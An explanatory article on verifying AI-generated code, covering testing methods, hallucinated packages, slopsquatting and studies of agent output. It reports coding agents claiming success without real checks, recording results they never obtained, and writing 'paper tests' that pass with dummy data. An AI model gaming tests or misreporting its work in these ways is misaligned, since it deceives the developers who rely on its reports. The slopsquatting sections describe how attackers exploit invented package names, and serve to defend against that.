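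Whether running the code is enough depends on the job. If a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph shows whether the code worked. But a program that merges two tables can run without an error and still drop half the patients. One researcher tested for this by running the code on two small made-up data files for which the right answer was easy to work out. By contrast, 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging mentioned no check other than running the code. When an error message goes away, the new code may have fixed the fault or may only be hiding it.

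The researchers also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. This confidence was almost unrelated to the number of different checks they reported, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, but they can't rule out that the accounts were too brief to reveal a connection.

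In LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), the software engineering professor Christian Kästner describes asking students to fix a security hole in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed an impressive-sounding fix that didn't work, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. Experienced developers might have done better, but they weren't given the assignment.

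The researchers seem to have read much less code than the developers in Huang's study. Years of experience probably don't explain the difference, since the checks the researchers reported hardly varied with programming experience. The tools are a more likely reason, because 62% of the researchers mainly used ChatGPT, while the developers had agents working directly in their projects, where a diff is easy to call up. The two studies also collected evidence very differently, so a researcher summing up a task in two sentences may not mention having read the code, even though an observer would have noticed it.

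### What people say and what they do

Some widely repeated figures about checking come from Sonar, which sells code-review software and so profits if people worry about their code. In January, Sonar (2026) announced that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code, "Yet Only 48% Verify It."

The announcement misstates the second figure. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives the wording that the 1,149 participants saw in October 2025, when they rated how far they agreed with a series of statements. The 96% is everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. The 48% is those who completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it. A developer who checks nineteen changes out of twenty could have chosen a weaker answer, and would then count as someone who doesn't verify. In the same survey, 95%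 said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

Even a well-worded survey depends on what people believe about themselves. Most of METR's developers said they read every line, but they spent little of their recorded time reviewing. Both can be true because short changes are quick to read, but a developer who reports reading every line may have only glanced at the code or may have studied it carefully.

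*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) compared the tasks developers gave an agent with those they did themselves. In March 2026, the researchers recorded ten experienced developers adding features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines. Each developer used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers supplied 136 automated tests that the developers could run but not read, and afterward asked the developers to explain their solutions.

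Four developers did well on both the tests and the explanations, passing 104.5 tests on average. They spent 1.5% of their time browsing the source code. They spent more time than the others trying out the running application, and they were the most likely to tell the agent what would count as finished. Another four did poorly on both, passing 43.5 tests on average. They spent more time reviewing the agent's output than the successful group did, and one in five of their prompts asked the agent to check its work.

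Of the remaining two, one asked for a check in almost 30% of prompts and passed 112 tests but couldn't explain the solution, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but explained the work well.

In this small group, the developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves, perhaps because they felt the agent had taken care of it. Qiao and colleagues warn against generalizing, and the study can't show that any habit caused success. For example, people whose work is going badly have more output to review. The findings do match those for the three developers in Huang's study who were working in unfamiliar areas. They also learned more from the program's behavior than from its code. The developer with 112 passing tests shows why a working program isn't always enough, because someone will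 eventually have to change it.

Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that it is still unclear how professionals check generated code. They have surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 people about why they prefer some checks and avoid others.

### Start small, and decide what counts as right

Experienced developers exercise much of their control before the agent writes any code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers watched the agent work and reviewed the result, but they also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. A programmer can start doing the same by cutting the work into small pieces and writing down what a correct result would be.

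The formula from the previous section, (G + V)/p, shows when it helps to request code in small pieces. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the draft. If the mistakes are independent, the model gets all ten steps right only 35% of the time. Suppose also that a prompt takes two minutes regardless of its size, and that checking takes two minutes per step. Requesting all ten steps at once and retrying until they are right takes (2 + 20)/0.35, or about 63 minutes. Requesting one step at a time takes (2 + 2)/0.9 minutes per step, or about 44 minutes in total, despite the extra prompts.

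The result reverses with a better model. If each step is right 99% of the time, requesting everything at once takes about 24 minutes and going step by step takes 40. So the median of 1.8 steps per prompt suited the models of 2025 but may not suit later ones. However, large changes may take longer to check per step than small ones, which would favor smaller pieces. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review.

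A written specification of what counts as right also makes an agent less likely to misunderstand the task, and makes any misunderstanding easier to spot. In that survey, 65% reported interrupting an agent because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason.

It is best to write the specification before generating the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely prepare tests before they prompt. The model then writes the tests along with the code, so the tests are not independent evidence that the code is right. If the model's code starts free shipping above €50 instead of at €50, its tests may well repeat the mistake. A sentence that the programmer wrote beforehand is independent of the model's mistake.

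Suppose a company wants to divide a bill among several accounts, such as an electricity bill among departments by floor area. It needs a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. The inputs are the total in whole cents and a list of weights, one for each account. The result is a list of shares, also in whole cents. An account's exact share is the total multiplied by the account's weight and divided by the sum of all the weights, but this is often not a whole number of cents.

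A programmer could write the specification like this, and leave the rest to the model:

```python
def split(total, weights):
    """Split total, in whole cents, in proportion to weights.

    Return one share per weight, in whole cents.
    The shares must add up to total.
    Each share must be less than one cent away from
    total * weight / sum(weights).
    """
```

Both rules are necessary. If three accounts with equal weights split 100 cents, each exact share is 33⅓ cents. Rounding each share to 33 satisfies the rule that shares must be close to their exact values, but they add up to 99, which breaks the rule about the total.

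An obvious repair, charging the last account whatever is left, works for three accounts but not for seven. Three accounts pay 33, 33 and 34 cents. With seven equal accounts, the first six pay 14 cents each and the last pays 16. These shares add up to 100, but the last account's exact share is about 14.29 cents, so it pays 1.71 cents too much. Only the rule about exact values reveals this mistake.

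It is worth checking that a specification can be satisfied before giving it to a model. This one can be, provided that the total is zero or more, no weight is negative, and at least one weight is above zero. The program can round every share down, then give one extra cent each to some of the accounts that lost a fraction until no cents are left over. Each of those accounts lost less than a cent, so there are always fewer leftover cents than accounts that lost a fraction. No account needs a second extra cent, and every share stays less than one cent from its exact value.

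Writing the rules down also raises questions that the company might otherwise discover only in its accounts. These rules don't determine which department pays the leftover cent, so 34, 33 and 33 is as correct as 33, 33 and 34. If the company wants the same department to pay it every month, it has to add a rule. It also has to decide how to handle refunds, which would make the total negative.

Once the rules are settled, anyone can check a list of shares by adding them up and comparing each with its exact value, without knowing how the function calculated them.

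## Running the code

Suppose the programmer gives the specification for `split` to a model, and the model returns this:

```python
import math

def split(total, weights):
    return math.apportion(total, weights)
```

Python's `math` module has no function called `apportion`. The programmer tries the code with `split(100, [1, 1])`, which should divide 100 cents equally between two accounts, and Python stops:

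```
AttributeError: module 'math' has no attribute 'apportion'
```

Python also prints the line where the error occurred. A chatbot user can paste the message back into the conversation, while a coding agent gets it automatically because it runs the code itself. Willison, in *Agentic manual testing*, calls this ability the defining characteristic of a coding agent. The second attempt does without the invented function:

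```python
def split(total, weights):
    whole = sum(weights)
    return [round(total * w / whole) for w in weights]
```

This version calculates each exact share and rounds it to the nearest cent. `split(100, [1, 1])` now returns 50 and 50, as the specification requires. Seeing no error message, an agent may well stop here and report success. But both exact shares were already whole numbers, so rounding changed nothing, and the run doesn't show whether the code correctly splits a bill that leaves a cent over.

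### What the language tools catch

Some checks take no effort beyond starting them. In languages such as C++ and Rust, a compiler translates the whole program before it runs and rejects code with a missing bracket, a function that doesn't exist, or text where a number belongs. Python looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them, so a call to an invented function can go unnoticed on a line that rarely runs.

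A type checker closes much of this gap. It is a program that inspects code without running it and works out what kind of data each part handles. The programmer can help it by declaring the kinds in advance:

```python
def split(total: int, weights: list[int]) -> list[int]:
```

According to the declaration, `split` takes a whole number and a list of whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. A type checker would now report the invented function. It would also report a version that doesn't round, because division in Python produces fractional numbers. It would accept a version that returns 33, 33 and 33 for a bill of 100 cents, since those are whole numbers too. Compilers and type checkers compare code with the rules of the language and the programmer's declarations, which don't include the rule that the shares must add up to the bill.

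### Are invented names harmless?

Willison argues that invented functions do little harm because the first run exposes them. Krycho (2025), replying within days in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, agrees that these are the least dangerous mistakes but considers them a reason for more suspicion. He argues that a tool that makes mistakes about something so basic and easy to look up will certainly make subtler ones too. By this reasoning, programmers who lost confidence after seeing an invented function reacted sensibly.

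The two positions are compatible. Willison is talking about how much trouble one mistake causes, and Krycho about what it suggests about the rest of the draft. In the earlier calculation, an invented name adds almost nothing to the checking time V, but it should lower the programmer's estimate of p, the chance that the attempt is right. Krycho's "certainly" is too strong for any single draft, which may be fine once someone corrects the name. But his warning holds up well in general. With `split`, for example, the attempt that followed the crash had a less obvious fault.

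Agents make Krycho's clue harder to use, because they usually remove the invented names before anyone reads the code but leave the subtler mistakes in. A programmer who finds no silly errors in an agent's finished work can therefore infer little about whether it contains subtler ones.

Willison's claim also has an exception, which involves packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package under an unused name. If models tend to invent a particular name, an attacker can register it and wait for programmers to install it. The install command then succeeds instead of exposing the error, and the attacker's code can run on the programmer's machine before the generated program starts. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

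Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages were needed, as a user might after an error. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations they collected, 19.7% named packages that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. The repeated names are the useful ones for an attacker, who can collect them by querying the model.

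Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models the same prompts in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Attackers have been slow to exploit them. Six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

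Programmers and agents try to install packages that models made up. Willison (2024) reported one case eleven months before he called invented names the least harmful mistakes. The security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes a later case, where an invented name got into written instructions for agents. The name `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, appeared in 237 repositories before any such package existed. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 with an empty package. Automatic scanners download everything new on the first day, but after that the package still got one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions.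 His employer sells protection against such attacks, but the repositories were public and anyone could have registered the name first.

Checking that a package exists doesn't help much, because an attacker's package exists too, and many innocent packages have misleading names. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The command works, but it installs an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on the user's own computer. An automatic classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as suspect, and about half of those names were already on PyPI.

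With `tabula`, the program would probably crash as soon as it tried to open a PDF. A malicious package might do everything the programmer expected while also doing something harmful. It is safer to copy the package name from the project's documentation and check who publishes the package and how long they have been publishing it.

### A procedure for trying code out

Willison writes that almost every time in his career he assumed some code worked without running it, he later regretted it. Willison mentions branches that rarely run and error messages he didn't expect to occur, neither of which comes up when someone tries a program once in the ordinary way. A more useful trial goes through several kinds of run:

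1. **Run the ordinary case.** Choose an input whose result is easy to work out, and write the expected result down first. For `split`, this is 100 cents between two equal accounts.
2. **Run the boundary cases.** These are inputs where the rule changes or where there is nothing, one or too much of something. For the web shop, try orders of €49.99, €50 and €50.01. For `split`, try a total of zero, a single account, and a total that doesn't divide evenly. With three equal accounts, the repaired version returns 33, 33 and 33, and nobody pays the last cent.
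3. **Run realistic data where it can do no harm.** Last month's electricity bills will include departments with odd floor areas that nobody would think to make up. Use a copy of the data, a test account for payments, and a machine or container (a sealed-off environment on a computer) without access to real customers.
4. **Look at the output and at what else changed.** A billing program may print the correct shares and also record them twice, send an email to every department, or overwrite last month's file. Comparing the database before and after the run will show this, and the screen may not.
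5. **Make the code fail on purpose.** Enter nonsense, remove a file it needs, or disconnect the network. `split(100, [0, 0])` stops with a division-by-zero error, which is acceptable. `split(100, [2, -1])` returns 200 and −100 without any error, so a mistyped weight would charge one department twice the whole bill.

All this takes a few minutes for a function as small as `split`. For a larger program, an agent can do some of the work. Willison has his agents start the program, send it requests and explore how it responds. For websites, they operate a real browser and take screenshots, which the model examines. He reports that this often reveals problems that automated tests missed, such as a server that crashes on startup or a button that never appears.

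An agent can also write down results it never obtained. Willison built a tool called Showboat partly for this reason. It runs a command and copies the actual output into a report, so the report doesn't rely only on the agent's account of what happened. He still likes to see a feature working himself before he releases it.

### What a run leaves out

A run tests only the instructions the computer carried out, with the values it had at the time. Suppose someone tries the faulty shipping rule from the first section on five random order amounts between €0 and €100. There are 10,001 possible amounts in cents, and the rule is wrong for only one of them, so the chance of finding the mistake is about 0.05%. A person who reads "€50 or more" and tries exactly €50 finds it immediately. Each independent yes-or-no decision added in sequence also doubles the number of possible routes through a program,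 so ten decisions allow 1,024 routes, of which a thorough afternoon of manual testing might cover thirty.

Even well-chosen inputs reveal a bug only if someone can recognize a wrong output. An oracle, in software testing, is a way to judge whether a result is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. `split` has an excellent oracle because anyone can add up the shares, but a simulation of next year's electricity demand has a poor one because people run it to get an answer they don't already know.

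The difficulty is common in research. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) is about scientists who study where different cells lie in a tissue. It points out that running an analysis can show that the code runs, but judging whether the analysis suits the science may require tissue images and knowledge of the specimen. A wrong map of cells can look as convincing as a right one. Of the researchers' accounts that O'Brien and colleagues classified, only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a known earlier result, and 8.9% mentioned consulting a reference, such as documentation, published work or an existing program.

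Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that someone can judge whether the output is correct, either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals judged AI-written analyses of marketing data, with the code explained in plain language. Although the researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for some, they frequently missed flaws serious enough to spoil a business decision, including many that required no technical knowledge to recognize.

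A programmer without a full oracle can often find a partial one by simplifying the problem to a case with a known answer. In a simulation of falling objects, for example, a ball dropped from 20 meters without air resistance must land after about two seconds, which a school formula confirms, and adding air resistance must make it land later. A program that fails either check is wrong, but one that passes both may still have the wrong amount of air resistance, and finding that out requires measuring a real fall. Data analysts can do something similar by planting a known effect in made-up data and checking whether the program recovers it.

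### Making the values easier to see

A mistake is often hard to find from the final output, because many steps lie between the two. Programmers have long used print statements to display values partway through, but adding, moving and removing them is tedious. In live programming, the editor runs the code continuously and shows the values next to the lines that produce them.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this display helps people judge generated code. Of the 17 participants, all but two were students. Eight used a Python editor with the live display, and nine used the same editor with a Run button instead. Everyone did two tasks, with ten minutes and five AI suggestions for each. One task was to find the most frequent pair of neighboring letters in a text, taking the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie,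 and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

The researchers counted a judgment as successful if the participant submitted correct code, or understood what was wrong but ran out of time while fixing it. All eight people with the live display succeeded on both tasks. In the other group, three people failed each task.

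The three who failed the letter task submitted wrong code and thought it was right. One of them never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the text provided and didn't notice that two pairs had tied. One of these two had also relied on a code comment that ties were resolved alphabetically, which the code didn't do. The three who failed the dog task ran out of time while still comparing suggestions. One had been adding a print statement to each suggestion in turn and lost track of which had looked promising.

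The groups are small. If the display made no difference, a result as lopsided as three failures in nine against none in eight would still occur about 21% of the time. The six failures came from five people, so counting people who failed gives five in nine against none in eight, which would occur only about 3% of the time. But the study doesn't report this comparison, and choosing what to count after seeing the results tends to make an effect look stronger than it is.

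The participants' behavior is more convincing evidence. In the letter task, five of the eight people with the display discovered the tie by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person in the other group. In the dog task, people with the display spent a median of 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% in the other group, and found the work less demanding. They didn't finish significantly faster in either task. In a separate charting task, the two groups spent about the same share of their time reading, probably because the chart already showed everyone what each line of code did.

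Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that making generated code easier to inspect prevents people from trusting it too much or too little. An effect in that direction is plausible, but a study of 17 people working on short, self-contained problems can't establish that conclusion. The display also works only if the program is complete enough to run and someone supplies an input that exposes mistakes. For example, neither group would have seen the mistake if the text had not contained a tie.

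Later tools apply the idea to the work of agents, and mostly display the agent's steps instead of the program's values. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's session as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, half of them with the diagram and half with an ordinary text log. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, taking 100 seconds. The researchers who built the tool also wrote the questions, which covered what the agent had done and where it had gone wrong. Answering them correctly didn't require knowing whether the finished program works.

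A clearer display can also mislead users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed an agent's steps in the usual list. A redesigned interface made users more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it marked requirements as met with prominent green checkmarks, some of them mistaken. The live display in the earlier experiment showed that two pairs of letters had the same count but didn't indicate whether the result was correct, so the participant had to remember what the task required in a tie.

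## Writing tests

The programmer who tried `split` with three equal accounts knows that a cent goes missing. The model's next attempt may fix that but break the two-account case, so the programmer has to repeat every trial after every change. If the trials are written as tests, the computer can repeat them.

### Tests from examples

An example test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer:

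```python
def test_two_equal_accounts():
    assert split(100, [1, 1]) == [50, 50]
```

Python's `assert` raises an error if the condition after it is false. With a tool such as pytest, one command runs all of a project's tests and lists the failures. An agent can run the same command after each edit and keep working until all the tests pass, so the programmer doesn't have to look at the failed attempts.

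For three accounts, it is tempting to write `assert split(100, [1, 1, 1]) == [34, 33, 33]`. This would reject the faulty version, but it would also reject 33, 33 and 34, which the specification allows. It is better to test only what the specification requires:

```python
def test_three_equal_accounts():
    assert sum(split(100, [1, 1, 1])) == 100
```

The version that rounds each share fails this test. Suppose the agent reads the error message and writes this instead:

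```python
def split(total, weights):
    whole = sum(weights)
    shares = [total * w // whole for w in weights]
    shares[0] += total - sum(shares)
    return shares
```

The function computes each share with `//`, which divides and rounds down, then charges the leftover cents to the first account. Three accounts now pay 34, 33 and 33, and both tests pass. This version can't fail the sum rule on any bill, because the first account always pays whatever is missing.

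It can still break the one-cent rule. Like the earlier repair that charged the last account whatever was left, it makes one of seven equal accounts pay 16 cents instead of about 14.29. An example test would catch this only if someone thought to try seven accounts.

### Tests from rules

With a property-based test, the programmer writes down a rule and lets the computer choose the inputs. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

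```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 100_000),
       st.lists(st.integers(0, 1_000), min_size=1))
def test_split(total, weights):
    whole = sum(weights)
    assume(whole > 0)
    shares = split(total, weights)
    assert len(shares) == len(weights)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    for share, w in zip(shares, weights):
        assert abs(share * whole - total * w) < whole
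```

The lines after `@given` describe the inputs, which are a total of up to €1,000 and a list of weights. `assume` discards lists in which every weight is zero. The assertions then check the three requirements in the specification. The last one multiplies both sides of the one-cent rule by the sum of the weights, which avoids the small rounding errors that computers make with fractions.

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails, since a bill of €734.19 split among 23 departments is hard to think about. For the version that rounds each share, the smallest failing input is a bill of one cent split between two departments with equal weights. Python rounds each half-cent share to zero, so nobody pays. For the version that favors the first department, the smallest failing input is a bill of one cent with weights 0, 1 and 1,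 where the first department pays the whole bill despite having no floor area.

The method described with the specification, which gives one extra cent each to accounts that lost a fraction, satisfies both rules:

```python
def split(total, weights):
    whole = sum(weights)
    shares = [total * w // whole for w in weights]
    left = total - sum(shares)
    for i, w in enumerate(weights):
        if left > 0 and total * w % whole > 0:
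            shares[i] += 1
            left -= 1
    return shares
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, which is above zero exactly when rounding down lost something.

A property-based test can pass incorrect code if its rules are incomplete. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends such tests for generated code, gives an example that checks whether each number in a sorting function's result is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in a similar test. The test must also check that the result contains the same numbers as the input. The essay's ordinary example, that sorting 1, 3, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, would have caught the empty list, so it is worth keeping a few examples alongside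 the rules.

### Regression tests and the cost of testing

A regression is a fault in something that used to work. Any test can guard against regressions if the team keeps it and reruns it after later changes, but programmers often write one specifically after finding a bug. The case with seven accounts would make a good regression test for `split`. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) advises asking the model for such a test whenever a bug turns up. The test takes little work to write, because the input that triggered the bug is known and somebody has usually worked out the right answer by then.

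The earlier calculation shows when a test pays for itself. Suppose writing it takes T minutes and reduces the time to check an attempt from V to v. Retrying until the code is right then takes T + (G + v)/p on average instead of (G + V)/p, which is an improvement if

T < (V − v)/p

A test that replaces a ten-minute check with a one-minute one saves nine minutes per attempt. If half of the model's attempts are right, a task takes two attempts on average, so the test saves time overall if it takes less than 18 minutes to write. If nine in ten are right, the limit is ten minutes. Tests therefore save more time when the model often fails. They also save time again whenever the code changes. If half of attempts are right and each takes five minutes of prompting and waiting, a later change covered by the same tests would take 12 minutes on average instead of 30. These figures assume that the test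 catches as many errors as the ten-minute check did, which is often untrue.

Writing a test adds nothing for a graph that someone will draw once and look at. Example tests suit rules with few boundaries. If shipping is free for orders of €50 or more and costs €4.90 for others, tests at €49.99 and €50 cover the interesting cases. A property-based test would add little there, because the only complete rule it could check is the one the code already states.

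Property-based tests are most useful when a result is easier to check than to calculate and there are too many inputs to list. Splitting a bill is one example. Another is saving a document to a file and reading it back, where the programmer needs only the rule that the document comes back unchanged. Finding the rule and describing valid inputs takes extra work. A careless description produces false alarms, such as a report that `split` fails when all the weights are zero, and someone has to investigate each one.

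### Who should write the tests, and when

A programmer who writes the test before the code can check that the test fails first. The old shipping code charged €4.90 for every order, so a test for free shipping on a €50 order must fail on that code. If it passes, it isn't testing the new rule. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI dropped in February, uses this idea to grade agents. OpenAI explains that each task has some tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and regression tests that must pass both times.

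A test written after the code can turn a mistake into a requirement. If an agent takes the expected result from its own version of `split`, which rounds, the test passes only if the function returns 33, 33 and 33. The test will fail when someone corrects the function, and an agent that assumes the tests are correct may then put the mistake back.

Bridgeford and colleagues also warn of "paper tests", in which a model fills in made-up data or dummy functions so that the test passes without checking the real logic. For `split`, a test might replace the function with a stand-in that returns 34, 33 and 33, and then confirm that it returned those numbers.

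Programmers don't have to type every test themselves. Bridgeford and colleagues find models exceptionally good at suggesting boundary cases that a programmer might miss. It makes sense for the programmer to decide on the rules and the expected results, and for the model to propose further cases and write the surrounding code. If the model has to supply the expected results too, it can do so in a new session that contains the specification but not the implementation. It then can't copy the code's output, though it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way in both sessions. Someone should therefore read the tests, which is usually quick. The rules for `split` take three assertions, and a person who can't follow the function can still judge whether the shares ought to add up to the bill.

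Tests that models derive from documentation find real faults. Naziri and colleagues gave agents ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and two compilers, and had them write property-based tests. For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the rule being checked. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which described bugs that other people had reported independently after the model's training data ended. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected three.

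These agents were testing mature programs written by people, so they had no mistakes of their own to copy into the tests. Their bug reports still needed checking. In its first run on Python packages, the testing agent reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 from the more promising part of the list and judged 28 to be real.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A passing test may mean that the code is right or that the test would pass even if the code were wrong. Mutation testing distinguishes these cases. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

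Take the correct shipping rule, `return 0 if total >= 50 else 4.90`, and two tests, which expect an order of €30 to cost €4.90 to ship and an order of €80 to cost nothing. Six mutants give these results as the programmer adds tests:

| Planted fault | €30 and €80 | €50 added | €49.99 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | killed | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | killed | killed | killed |
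| `50` becomes `51` | survives | killed | killed |
| `50` becomes `49` | survives | survives | killed |
| `4.90` becomes `5.90` | killed | killed | killed |
| `0` becomes `1` | killed | killed | killed |
| **Mutation score** | **50%** | **83%** | **100%** |

The first mutant is the mistake that overcharged customers at exactly €50. The two original tests miss it even though they run every part of the code. Code coverage, a more common measure, wouldn't reveal this gap because it only counts how much of the program the tests run. *Etna* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses mutants instead because tests with higher coverage don't always find more bugs. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Meta has a system in which a language model writes tests and the mutation score, not coverage, guides the next round.

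A surviving mutant doesn't always point to a missing test. If prices are in whole cents, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49.99` makes no difference to any order, so no test could kill that mutant. Someone has to recognize such cases and leave them out of the score.

Tests with a perfect score can still miss a requirement that nobody wrote code for, because mutants are only changes to existing code. If the shop's owner meant free shipping only within the country and forgot to mention it, the four tests would still score 100%. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing, because the tests have to run again for each mutant. If one run of all the tests takes ten minutes, one computer would need about a week for a thousand mutants.

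*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) used this method to compare tests that Claude wrote for one program with those of Django and Pandas, two established Python projects. It concluded that all three sets probably give similar protection. But it also cites research showing that, among sets of tests of equal size, the mutation score only weakly predicts how well a set detects real faults. So the result is encouraging but doesn't settle whether Claude's tests are as good as the human-written ones.

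Mutants are very good at exposing tests that copy their expected results from the code. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes such a test in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped loop whose width should be twice their turn radius. One mutant lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 mutants of that code.

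Across four parts of the simulator, Canedo's property-based tests killed only 3 of 366 mutants that the example tests missed, while the example tests killed 64 that the property-based tests missed. These results come from one system by one author, but Canedo also cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz with a similar result. In 40 Python projects, tests killed 1,610 mutants. Unit tests killed 1,365 of them and property-based tests killed 467; some were killed by both.

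However, the projects had far more unit tests, and a single property-based test was about 50 times as effective as a single unit test. Running the property-based tests for longer would have helped little, since 96% of what they found turned up within 350 inputs. So adding a few property-based tests to a project's unit tests is efficient, but they don't replace the unit tests.

### Code that passes and that maintainers refuse

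Tests leave out much of what maintainers want from a change. In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They judged the pull requests as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the ones that had passed the benchmark's tests.

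METR had already adjusted that figure for strict or inconsistent reviewers. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted counts as reaching 50%. Before this adjustment, the maintainers' rejection rate for changes that passed was between half and two thirds.

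The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change. Some changes were poorly written, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Some broke something elsewhere in the project, and others didn't properly solve the problem even though they passed the tests. Code quality explains part of the gap, but some of the code was wrong in ways that more tests could have caught.

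Most of the refused changes also needed more than finishing touches. When METR also counted a change as a success if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents' scores were still about half their test scores.

The gap greatly affects how capable a model seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

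The agents in the study used models that are now old, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 the newest. Each agent also had a single attempt, whereas the people whose changes were merged had mostly revised them after comments from reviewers. METR suggests that better prompting or feedback could fix many of the problems, and doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore whether a change came with tests, which favored the agents. Newer agents still fall well short of maintainers' standards on FrontierCode 2.0, though its tasks are much harder.

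### Tests that refuse correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. Before dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the 138 of its 500 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a working solution that used a different name failed immediately. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

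OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, where bad tests will be concentrated, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower than in its sample. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR found that the tests had rejected acceptable changes for only 1 of the 27 issues it checked for this, but the sample was small and not random.

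OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. In this audit, the engineers also found tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. They considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review supervised by a researcher.

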